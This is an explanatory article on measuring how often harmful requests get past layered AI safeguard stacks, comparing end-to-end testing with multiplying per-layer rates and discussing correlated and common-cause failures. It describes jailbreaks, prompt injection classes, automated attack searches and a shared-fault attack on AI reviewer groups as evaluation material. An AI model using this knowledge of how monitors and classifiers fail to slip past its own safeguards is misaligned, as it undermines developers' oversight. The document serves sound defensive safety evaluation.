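# Testing AI safeguard stacks end to end versus multiplying per-layer results

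## Safeguard stacks and the rate at which attempts get through

Large language models can help with things that their developers do not want every user to be able to do, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers therefore train a model to refuse such requests and add other programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Each of these safeguards is a *layer*, and together they form a *safeguard stack*. A harmful request succeeds only if it gets past every layer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the usual reasoning for this "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026): no safeguard is perfect alone, but several together make a model very difficult to misuse.

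To judge how difficult a safeguard stack is to get past, a developer needs to know what share of harmful requests gets through every layer. The developer can attack the assembled stack and count the requests that get through, or measure the share that gets past each layer separately and multiply the results. The second method takes much less work, but its estimate can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

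### What an attempt meets on its way

A request to a chatbot usually goes first to an input classifier, a smaller automated model that looks for requests in a forbidden area. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when such a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model, which can give an attacker less help. If the classifier does not fire, the request reaches the main model, which may refuse. Models learn to refuse through training, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists several methods in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), including training on examples of refusals and on human feedback. If the model complies, an output classifier checks the answer and can block it. Google Cloud's documentation page *Safety (Responsible AI)* suggests the same layout to customers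 who build their own applications, with a fast, cheap model screening both the input and the main model's output.

Current stacks have more parts than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's internal activations while it writes an answer in higher-risk uses, and pause the answer if it seems likely to be harmful. A two-tier monitor also scans every conversation. Its first tier is a fast classifier that picks out content about biology or cybersecurity, and its second is a slower reasoning model that can block a response.

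The two tiers of that monitor should count as one layer, because multiplying per-layer results makes sense only for safeguards that every attempt has to get past. The reasoning model sees only content that the fast classifier flags, so an attempt that fools either tier gets past the monitor. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports a similar problem in an early version of its defence, in which a classifier decided which requests needed protection. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful test behaviours as safe, and those 116 went to the model with no defence.

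Agents, which are models that act through tools, for instance by running commands or editing files, need a further check because the harm may come from an action rather than an answer. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes a common arrangement in which each proposed action is checked by fixed rules that match patterns in its text, then by one or more language models acting as judges, and sometimes by a human reviewer. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra runs alongside the agent instead. It can pause the work, but OpenAI warns that a harmful action may happen before the monitor does so. A safeguard that reacts after the harm is not a layer for that attempt, even if it helps against the next one. This also applies to account bans and later analysis of misuse.

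A safeguard stack is separate from the model inside it, so one model can have two quite different failure rates. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released with two levels of safeguards.

### Attempts, bypasses and the attacks behind a rate

An *attempt* is one harmful request or harmful proposed action put to the stack. A *bypass* is an attempt that gets past a layer, or past the whole stack, and yields the harmful result. The *bypass rate* is the share of attempts that are bypasses. Anthropic instead uses "bypass" as a synonym for "jailbreak", meaning a technique for getting around safeguards. One such technique can produce thousands of bypasses as defined here.

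The rate at which attempts get through can depend heavily on which results the tester counts as harmful. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and blocks many low-risk ones as a safety margin. If one of these low-risk requests gets through, the user has evaded the classifier but obtained nothing dangerous. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. Whether that counts as a successful attempt depends on how the tester defined harmful results beforehand.

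Yang ran into a similar problem with actions that a layer refers to a human instead of allowing or blocking. With the same verdicts, one judge's miss rate on harmful actions was 1.4% when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they counted as misses.

A bypass rate also depends on the *attack distribution*, the mix of attempts that a test draws from or that the deployed stack will face. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. Its bypass rate was 0% for prompts that carried a machine-optimised string of characters and 100% for the hundred prompts that an automated search had composed from fluent sentences. A separate guard model in the same study varied much less, blocking 96% to 98% of prompts across three types of attack.

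Published refusal rates need the same care. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the preceding model, so 8.5% of those prompts got past the newer model's own refusals. OpenAI ran this test without the production classifiers and notes in the system card that it measures only "one layer".

### Two layers and the same attempts

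Suppose that two layers each let through about a tenth of all attempts. Whether the pair lets through a hundredth or a tenth depends on whether they miss the same ones. Yang's data make this concrete. Each layer judged the same 560 harmful actions, and two of the language-model judges missed 59 each:

| | Judge B misses | Judge B stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A misses | 29 | 30 | 59 |
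| Judge A stops | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

Judges A and B each missed 59 of 560 actions, or 10.5%. Of the 59 actions that A missed, B also missed 29, or 49%. This 49% is a *conditional bypass rate*, the rate at which a layer lets through attempts that have already passed the earlier layers. Two layers are *independent* if the conditional rate equals the overall rate, so that getting past A doesn't change the chance of getting past B. These two judges were far from independent. Multiplying 10.5% by 10.5% gives an expected 1.1% of actions, about six of the 560, getting past both, but 29 did, or 5.2%.

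The same judge B behaved very differently behind the fixed rules. The rules missed 75 actions, and B missed 7 of them, or 9.3%, close to its overall miss rate of 10.5%. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates predicts that 1.4% of actions get past both, and the measured rate was 1.3%. Seven cases are too few to prove independence, as Yang notes, and nobody in this study adapted attacks to the layers. But the two pairs show that a layer's miss rate on its own does not determine how much it adds to a stack.

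Alotaibi and Ahmed write the relation for two layers as an exact formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two bypass rates and ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures on the same inputs, then

rate for both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When ρ = 0, only the product remains. For the two judges, ρ is about 0.43, and the second term accounts for 4.1 of the 5.2 percentage points.

### The chain rule and a three-layer example

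For any number of layers there is an exact rule that needs no assumption about independence:

whole-stack rate = (layer 1's rate) × (layer 2's rate on what passed layer 1) × (layer 3's rate on what passed layers 1 and 2) × …

The rule is just arithmetic. If 500 of 10,000 attempts pass the first layer and 50 of those 500 pass the second, then 500/10,000 × 50/500 = 50/10,000, because the 500 cancels. A *product estimate* also multiplies, but it uses each layer's solo rate instead of the conditional rate the rule requires.

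The example from here on is a stack with three layers. When each layer is tested alone, the input classifier lets through 5% of attempts, the model's refusals let through 10%, and the output classifier lets through 2%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Out of 10,000 attempts, 500 would pass the first layer, 50 of those would pass the second, and one would pass the third.

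If the layers' failures overlap as much as these rates allow, the 200 attempts in 10,000 that the output classifier misses are all among the 500 that the input classifier misses, and those 500 are all among the 1,000 that the model fails to refuse. Then 200 attempts get through every layer, a rate of 2%, or 5% × 100% × 40% in the chain rule. The rate can't be higher, because the stack can't miss more attempts than its best layer does. This ceiling, which Yang also uses, assumes that each layer works the same in the stack as it did alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a layer that rewrites the prompt changes the input to later layers, so the same layers in a different order make a different system.

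So the three solo rates are compatible with a whole-stack rate 200 times their product. Much weaker dependence between the layers also matters. If the model fails to refuse 20% of the attempts that pass the input classifier, and the output classifier misses 10% of those, the whole-stack rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the product.

Figures from a deployed system suggest that the ceiling matters in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of harmful test examples that its monitor flagged at the prompt, in the generated text, and overall. In cybersecurity, the prompt stage missed 25.1%, the generation stage 20.2%, and the whole monitor 19.4%. If all three figures come from the same examples, multiplying the two stages' miss rates would have given 5.1%, and adding the prompt stage lowered the generation stage's miss rate by less than one percentage point. In biology, the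 prompt stage missed 12.3%, the generation stage 10.3%, and the whole monitor 5.2%, compared with a product of 1.3%.

### Where a target rate comes from

The *target rate* is the highest whole-stack bypass rate that a safety claim allows. It equals the number of successes the developer can accept divided by the number of attempts it expects. With 10,000 serious attempts a year and at most one expected success, the target is 1 in 10,000, which equals the product in the example. At the 2% ceiling, the same number of attempts would lead to 200 expected successes.

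If the 10,000 attempts succeed or fail independently, a stack that just meets the target of one expected success a year still has a 63% chance of letting at least one through in that year. To keep that chance below 10%, the success rate would have to be about 1 in 95,000.

Both inputs are judgements about the threat. For biological weapons, OpenAI argues that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps, so one response getting past one layer is less of a concern. A developer who accepts this might count whole campaigns instead of single requests. There would be fewer campaigns than requests, and the target rate could be higher.

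### The two methods

An *end-to-end test* runs attempts against the assembled stack and counts those that pass every layer. The count reflects any tendency of the layers to fail together and any effect one layer has on another's input, so the tester doesn't have to make assumptions about dependence. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 this way with the best universal jailbreak it had found, a technique that works across many forbidden requests. With blocking switched off, the attack succeeded on 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. It succeeded on 10.0% with the original safeguards and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. Verifying a low target rate takes many attempts. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 attempts will find no bypass about nine times in ten, but the same test will also find none about six times in ten for a stack five times worse. Distinguishing the two stacks with confidence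 takes tens of thousands of attempts.

Multiplying the solo rates takes far fewer attempts, because each rate is high enough to observe. In the example, 1,000 attempts against each layer would yield about 50, 100 and 20 bypasses, enough to estimate all three rates fairly well. But the product is reliable only if the layers fail independently, which is doubtful because some harmful requests are harder than others for any layer to recognise. Developers try to make the layers more independent. OpenAI, for example, trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers in order to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Whether this works has to be measured, and solo tests cannot measure it because they do not record how the layers handle the same attempt.

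## Multiplying per-layer results

Suppose a developer tests each of three layers separately with 299 attempts, and none gets through. A layer with a true bypass rate above 1% would block all 299 attempts less than 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that each layer's bypass rate is at most 1%. This limit is a *zero-failure bound*, the upper confidence limit on the bypass rate after a test with no bypasses. Multiplying the three bounds gives one in a million, from a total of 897 attempts. An end-to-end test would need about three million attempts without a bypass to support the same figure.

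### How much confidence the product carries

Even if the layers fail independently, the product of three 95% confidence bounds does not automatically hold with 95% confidence. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The Bonferroni inequality adds these chances to get at most 15%, which guarantees only 85% confidence that all three bounds hold at once. To restore 95%, the developer can divide the allowed 5% of error equally among the layers, so that each bound has to hold with 98.3% confidence. Keeping the bounds at their original level then takes 408 clean attempts per layer instead of 299. With 299, each bound rises to 1.36% and the product to 2.5 in a million.

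The 85% is a lower bound that holds whatever the tests find, and it is very pessimistic when all three find no bypass. If the product of the true rates were one in a million or more, the chance of seeing no bypass in 897 attempts would be at most 0.99⁸⁹⁷, or about 0.012%. Three equal rates of 1% are the combination most likely to produce no bypasses, because if one layer's rate is lower, another's must be higher, and that layer's test would probably find a bypass. By the same calculation, 100 attempts per layer with no bypass would give 95% confidence that the product is below one in a million.

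Sampling error is therefore a minor problem for the product estimate. The major problem is that 300 attempts can replace three million only if the layers fail independently. Without that assumption, and provided that each layer works the same alone as in the stack, the 897 clean attempts show only that the whole-stack bypass rate is below about 1 in 300. Because no layer's bypass rate can be lower than the stack's, this is the same bound that 897 clean end-to-end attempts would give. The difference between this bound and one in a million comes from assuming independence.

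### Two calculations from 2026

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer stack for government chatbots and estimates how often an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation would get past four of the layers. It assumes bypass rates of 30% for a filter that judges the meaning of messages, 15% for a component that tracks risk across the conversation, 20% for an anomaly detector and 5% for human reviewers. Patil chose these rates from the literature and did not measure them. Multiplying them gives a combined bypass rate of 0.045% (0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05).

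The 5% for human reviewers is the weakest of these inputs. Patil justifies it by saying that reviewers catch most flagged cases, but reviewers see only the conversations that the automated layers flag. An attempt that gets past all three layers will usually raise no flag. If reviewers never see it, the 5% doesn't apply and the product is 0.9%, twenty times as high.

Patil does not rely on independence alone, and recalculates the result for layers that tend to fail together. The formula is product^(1 − ρ) × (weakest layer's rate)^ρ, where ρ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete dependence. The published results are two to three times higher than this formula gives:

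| ρ | Whole-stack rate as published | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The 8.2% is also impossible under Patil's assumptions, because the combined bypass rate can't exceed the best layer's 5%. The formula breaks this limit as ρ approaches 1, where it gives the weakest layer's 30%. Either column still shows how fragile the 0.045% estimate is. Patil also simulated four of the automated layers, which detected all 40 gradual attacks. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 91% to 100%, so the true bypass rate could be as high as 9%, or 200 times the estimate.

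Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, multiply separately for each class of attack, using rates that they describe as illustrative. In a direct injection, the user types an instruction meant to override the model's own. In an indirect injection, the instruction sits in a document that the model retrieves. In unauthorised retrieval, the user obtains documents that they have no right to see. The share of attempts that still succeed falls very differently in the three classes:

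| Layers in place | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Unauthorised retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusals | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Plus input classifier | 12% | 76% | 100% |
| Plus output filter | 6.0% | 42% | 100% |
| Plus access control on documents | 6.0% | 42% | 2% |
| Plus a separate model for untrusted documents | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2% |

The input classifier does little against indirect injection because it screens the user's prompt and never sees the retrieved document. The last layer works because the model that reads untrusted documents has no permissions to misuse. Only one of the five layers does anything about unauthorised retrieval, so counting layers overstates the protection against it. A simulation of 2,000 requests per class came within 1.5 percentage points of these results, but it also assumes that the layers are independent, so it cannot support that assumption.

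Multiplying class by class also avoids the error caused by pooling the classes. On an equal mix of direct and indirect injections, the first three layers, each tested alone, let through 60%, 62.5% and about 53% of attempts, which gives a product of about 20%. The true rate is 24%, the average of 6% for direct injections and 42% for indirect ones. The layers are independent within each class but not over the mix, because the attempts that get past the first layer are mostly indirect injections, which are also more likely to get past the second.

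### What a small correlation does

For two layers, the error in the product is the second term of Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula, ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the layers' failures and not Patil's factor. That term is the covariance of the two failures. The formula follows almost directly from the definition of covariance, as a short proof in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows, and it means that any positive correlation pushes the true rate above the product. How far depends heavily on how good the layers are. With a correlation of 0.1, which would look unimportant in most fields, two equally good layers behave like this:

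| Each layer's bypass rate | Product | True rate for both | True rate ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 |

The product of the layers' miss rates becomes less reliable as the layers get better, which is also when a developer most wants to use it. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful actions, a correlation of only 0.01 between their misses makes the true combined miss rate about twice the product. The median of Yang's four correlations between the fixed rules and the language-model judges was 0.014 when referrals to a human count as misses, but none of the four differed significantly from zero. A correlation of 0.014 makes little difference in Yang's data, where layers miss around a tenth of harmful actions, but it would make the true rate 2.4 times the product for two layers that each miss 1%.

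Correlated layers can still be worth having because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second layer helps whenever it stops anything the first lets through. In the middle row of the table, the second layer cuts the bypass rate from 1% to 0.109%, about ninefold, whereas multiplying the per-layer rates would give a hundredfold cut.

The correlation is harder to interpret when the layers' miss rates differ, because its maximum is then below 1. If a model's refusals miss 10% of attempts and an output classifier misses 2%, the correlation can be at most 0.43. At that value, every attempt the classifier misses also gets past the refusals, so the two layers together let through 2%, ten times the 0.2% that multiplying their miss rates gives. Yang's two judges had equal miss rates, so the same correlation meant that only about half of their misses overlapped.

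With three or more layers, correlations between pairs no longer determine the whole-stack rate. Suppose three layers each let through 10% of attempts and every pair is uncorrelated, so each pair lets through 1%. If the same attempts get past every pair, 1% get past all three layers, which is ten times the 0.1% predicted by multiplying the per-layer rates. If no attempt gets past more than two layers, the whole-stack rate is zero. A tester who checked the layers only in pairs would find no correlation in either case.

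### Varying difficulty

Layers can fail together even if nothing connects them, because some attempts are harder to stop than others. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Engineers wanted to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and letting the versions vote on each output. They hoped the versions would fail independently, as they assumed separate hardware parts do.

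Eckhardt and Lee describe each input x by its difficulty θ(x), the share of all programs that teams might write for the task that would fail on x. A randomly chosen program fails on x with probability θ(x), and two programs chosen independently both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

rate for both = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product estimate and the second is its error. The error is a variance, which is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as the product predicts. They match the prediction only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each show tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but both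 show tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

A safeguard stack can have a much wider spread of difficulty than this. Suppose that 90% of attempts are easy to stop and get past any given layer 1% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and get past it half the time. On any given attempt, the layers succeed or fail independently. Out of 10,000 attempts, the expected numbers that get through are:

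| | Easy attempts | Hard attempts | Total | Product estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | |
| Past one layer | 90 | 500 | 590 | 590 |
| Past two layers | 0.9 | 250 | 251 | 35 |
| Past three layers | 0.009 | 125 | 125 | 2 |

Testing any layer alone would show a bypass rate of 5.9%. Multiplying the rates for two layers gives 0.35%, but the true rate is 2.5%, seven times higher. For three layers, the true rate is about sixty times the product.

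The table also shows where the error comes from. Hard attempts make up 10% of those that reach the first layer but 85% of those that get through it, so the second layer lets through 43% of the attempts that reach it. After that, almost all the remaining attempts are hard, and each extra layer only halves the rate. A developer in this position would gain more from a layer that handles hard attempts well than from several more layers of the same kind.

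Eckhardt and Lee found that much milder variation can also make the estimate badly wrong. In one of their examples, 98.98% of inputs cause no failures, and the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. The average program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, five programs voting by majority would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the varying difficulty in the example, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. A safeguard stack differs from majority voting because it fails only if every layer does, but in both cases multiplying failure rates gives the wrong answer because some inputs are harder than others.

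Some evidence suggests that difficulty matters this much for AI safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how easily an attack could get each harmful behaviour out of a model with no safeguards around it. When pairs that included the guard model were excluded, accounting for this measure of difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards. The share was about half as large on a model with stronger safety training. Yang attributed between 31.8% and 61.8% of the association between judges to difficulty, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined. Neither study can show how much of the remaining association comes from other features the layers share and how much from difficulty that the measure failed to capture.

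This limits what developers can achieve by building layers separately, as OpenAI does with Astra's biology safeguards. Separate training may remove weaknesses the layers would otherwise share, but a well-disguised request will still be harder to recognise than a blunt one.

### Shared causes

In the difficulty model each layer still has its own chance to stop a hard attempt. Sometimes a single fault defeats all the layers at once. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives the usual formula in a study of the protective systems at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. If a shared cause defeats both layers with probability q_cc, and the layers otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then

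rate for both = q_cc + (1 − q_cc)q₁q₂

When q_cc is small, this is approximately q_cc + q₁q₂. Suppose that q₁ and q₂ are both 1% and that the shared cause affects 0.1% of attempts. Attempts then bypass both layers 0.11% of the time, which is eleven times q₁q₂, and the shared cause accounts for ten of every eleven bypasses. Reducing q₁ and q₂ tenfold would lower the bypass rate only to about 0.10%. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would not lower it below 0.10% either.

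Testing the two layers separately would show a bypass rate of 1.1% for each, but would not show that 0.1 percentage points of that rate come from attempts that defeat every layer. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.012%, about a ninth of the true rate.

Darapaneni and colleagues give two likely reasons why layers in an AI stack miss the same inputs. One is a common model family, since an input that fools a model will probably also fool a judge built from the same model. The other is language. If an input classifier cannot read Telugu written in Latin script, an output classifier with similar training probably cannot either, so miss rates measured in English are a poor guide to how the stack will handle such text. Patil's simulation contains a third example, in which the anomaly detector gets most of its signals from the same text-embedding model as the meaning filter. On 416 harmful requests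 from a public benchmark, the anomaly detector alone flagged 16.8%, but adding it and a pattern-matching layer to the meaning filter raised the detection rate only from 70.9% to 71.2%. Multiplying the miss rates of just the meaning filter and the anomaly detector would have predicted 75.8%.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) shows how much a shared fault can raise the failure rate of a group of AI reviewers. It studied groups of three in which two votes decide. Without a fault, the group failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks. When the experimenters corrupted an observation that the reviewers shared, it failed on 99.6%. Given the fault, the reviewers still erred almost independently. Two of them failed on 92.7% and 95.8% of the tasks, and both failed on 88.4%, close to the 88.8% that multiplying their individual rates gives. If such a fault occurred in 1% of cases, it would cause over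 70% of the group's failures.

The formula is hard to use because q_cc is usually unknown. Engineers often estimate it as a fraction of each component's failures, known as the beta factor. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) derives beta factors of 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software in a nuclear plant's control system by scoring features such as separation, testing and safety culture. If two safeguards each missed 1% of attempts and shared 42.9% of their failures, together they would miss about 0.43%, which is 43 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their miss rates.

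Patil assumes a beta factor of at most 0.15 for CivicShield, based on the share of listed attack types that do not depend on how a layer detects them. Even this value, applied to the strongest layer's 5%, would allow a shared-cause rate of 0.75%, about seventeen times the headline estimate of 0.045%. There is no accepted default to use instead. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) warn in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that engineers cannot assume independence even between software components of different design, and that software lacks the experience on which other fields base their cautious rules of thumb.

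Using different technologies protects only against causes of failure they do not share. Sakharov notes that monitors at the collider measure very different physical quantities but may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. Similarly, two very different classifiers offer little protection if both receive their text from the same faulty program.

### When the product is too high

The product can also overstate the whole-stack rate when one layer tends to catch the attempts that another misses. Suppose half of all attempts use plain language and half use obscured text. One layer lets through 1% of the plain attempts and 19% of the obscured ones, and a second layer does the reverse. Each has an overall bypass rate of 10%, so the product is 1%. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.19% for both kinds of attempt, about a fifth of the product.

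This does not contradict Eckhardt and Lee, whose result is an average over programs drawn from the same population. They note that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. For layers of different kinds, the variance in their formula becomes a covariance between two sets of difficulties, which can be negative. Patil overlooks this possibility in a formula that treats the product of the per-layer rates as the lowest rate a stack can have. Some of Yang's pairs of a rule layer and a judge did slightly better than they would if the layers failed independently, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

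Testing each layer alone with attacks tailored to it can make the product too high for another reason. An attacker may find one wording that gets past a filter for improbable text and a different wording that gets past a guard model, which gives both layers high bypass rates. A real attempt needs a single wording that gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that far fewer inputs may get past every layer at once than the separate results suggest.

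Multiplying per-layer results can underestimate the share of attempts that get through every layer by much more than it can overestimate it. If two layers each let through 1% of attempts, the product is 1 in 10,000, but the true rate can be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100. The product can therefore be too high by at most 1 in 10,000, but too low by almost 1 in 100.

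## Experiments that compared per-layer estimates with the whole stack

Eckhardt and Lee's theory implies that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would by chance. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and every version ran on the same million random inputs. The average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two or more versions would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs, and three or more on fewer than one. The actual counts were 1,255 and 704.

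One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from California also failed each time. Multiplying their failure rates gives an expected 0.3 joint failures. Identical mistakes explain only some of the joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but that error made versions fail together on only eight inputs. Many other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated.

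In the long dispute that followed, Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version programming at UCLA, and three former students blamed the result on a casual classroom process and too little testing. A later UCLA experiment with stricter rules had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that its team removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which one of their critics had worked on and which also found dependent failures. They rejected independence only for one small program and did not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

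*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for programs written by AI agents. Its 48 versions produced 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Letting the versions vote still reduced failures significantly. Many of the faults came from a few weak points in the specification. Safeguards could share errors in the same way if a developer builds every layer from one written policy on harmful content.

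### Three meanings of failing together

A random input stays the same whichever program receives it, but an attacker can write a different prompt for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three comparisons:

| Comparison | What the tester does | What counts as a joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Attacks each layer separately, with prompts made for that layer | The layers let through the same harmful behaviour, perhaps on different prompts |
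| Same prompt | Sends identical prompts to every layer | The layers let through the same prompt |
| Assembled stack | Attacks the complete stack | One attempt gets past every layer in sequence |

The two-layer correlation formula applies only to the same-prompt comparison. None of the three results can substitute for another, because a prompt that gets past one layer may not get past the next.

The experiment put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. Its weak safety training was useful because attacks succeeded often enough to compare the layers. The filter for improbable text and a simple statistic for unusual tokens use only the prompt's text. Two probes, which are small classifiers, take the model's internal activations as input. The guard model checks both the prompt and the answer. A system prompt encourages Vicuna to refuse, and an aggregator sends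 Vicuna several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns a refusal or an answer, whichever most of the copies produced.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated search, supplied with information about which safeguards were in place, to look for a prompt that would elicit each of 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. They ran every search three times, for a total of 300 attempts per configuration. They then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023, which refuses much more readily than the first.

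In the same-behaviour comparison, any two of the six safeguards other than the guard model tended to fail on the same behaviours, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same search against Vicuna with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, because some behaviours are easier to elicit from Vicuna than others. No pair of safeguards exceeded that figure by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise, so these correlations don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses.

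In the same-prompt comparison, the text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 attack prompts, so both passed on Vicuna's own answers. The token statistic blocked only 7 prompts and the other probe only 30, while the guard model blocked 786. A correlation between layers can therefore mislead unless the tester also runs the prompts with no safeguards.

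### What the assembled stack let through

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the assembled stack's bypass rate from separate tests using the *intersection*, the share of behaviours on which every separate search succeeded. Unlike the product of the per-layer rates, the intersection depends on which behaviours got through. If six layers all fail on the same 70 of 100 behaviours, the intersection is 70%, while multiplying the six rates gives 12%.

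The table compares both estimates with the measured rates on Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not calculate the plain product, so the figures in that column come from multiplying their published single-layer rates.

| Stack | Product | Intersection | Best single layer | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter and token statistic | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 55% | 67% | 73% | 75% |
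| One probe and refusal prompt | 55% | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token statistic and aggregator | 48% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Six layers, without guard model | 14% | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

Without the guard model, the six layers let through 172 of 300 attempts. The intersection predicted 142, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0018). Multiplying the per-layer rates (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.72 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14) predicted only 43. All six layers together improved on the best single layer, but none of the four pairs did.

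Much of the product's error arises because multiplying the six layers' rates counts Vicuna's own resistance six times. Each layer was tested together with Vicuna, and attempts against Vicuna with no safeguards succeeded on only 74% of the behaviours. Dividing each layer's rate by 74% gives the share of otherwise successful attempts that the layer lets through. Multiplying those shares together, and then by 74% once, gives 64% for the six layers and 2.6% for all seven, much closer to the measured 57.3% and 2.3%.

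This does not show that the layers fail independently, because most of them let through nearly everything that would have succeeded anyway. Multiplying their shares therefore hardly changes the result, whether or not their failures overlap. It does show that a developer who multiplies rates has to know what each rate includes. An input classifier's rate should count all the harmful prompts it passes, including those the model then refuses.

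The intersection was also too low in every row where the test could detect a difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to layers interacting, but luck in the search could explain much of it. Two searches that each succeed on 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62, will both succeed on about 67%. So intersecting two searches against Vicuna with no safeguards would lose about seven percentage points without any layers interacting. The gaps for the four pairs were 6.7 to 8.7 points. With six searches, at least one is more likely to fail by bad luck and remove a behaviour from the count.

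With the guard model included, the full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts. The intersection predicted 5, and the guard alone let through 9. These counts are too small to show whether the intersection was wrong. The plain product predicted about 1, which is harder to reconcile with the observed 7, although the three runs used the same hundred behaviours and so were not fully independent. The low rates are also specific to this attack, since a different kind of search got past the guard model 19% of the time.

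The results for Llama-2 were similar. The six layers without the guard let through 19 of 300 attempts, whereas the intersection predicted 4 and the best single layer let through 16 on its own. All seven layers together let through none.

Both models are small and old, and an imperfect automated grader decided which answers were harmful, so the exact rates are a poor guide to those of a current commercial stack. A more basic limit is that this kind of experiment works best on weak safeguards, because strong ones produce too few failures to compare. Dependence between layers is therefore hardest to measure when the layers are strong, which is when developers most need to know about it.

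### What happens to harmless requests

A stack can also block requests that it should answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts through the same safeguards around Vicuna. Tested separately, the layers refused 60 different prompts in total. The assembled stack refused 83, including all of those 60 and 23 that no layer had refused alone.

Multiplying the shares of harmless prompts that each layer lets through, which assumes the layers are independent, predicts that the stack will refuse 81% of them, close to the actual 83%. The estimate is close because two errors almost cancel. The layers tended to refuse the same prompts, which lowered the combined refusal rate to 60%, but running them together caused new refusals that raised it to 83%.

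The new refusals arise because some layers change Vicuna's input as well as allowing or blocking requests. The refusal prompt changes the instructions Vicuna receives, and the aggregator changes the text of the request. Vicuna may answer a request when only one change is made but refuse it when both are. These changes also affect the probes by altering the activations they read. Separate tests never combine the changes, so their results can't be used to predict the extra refusals.

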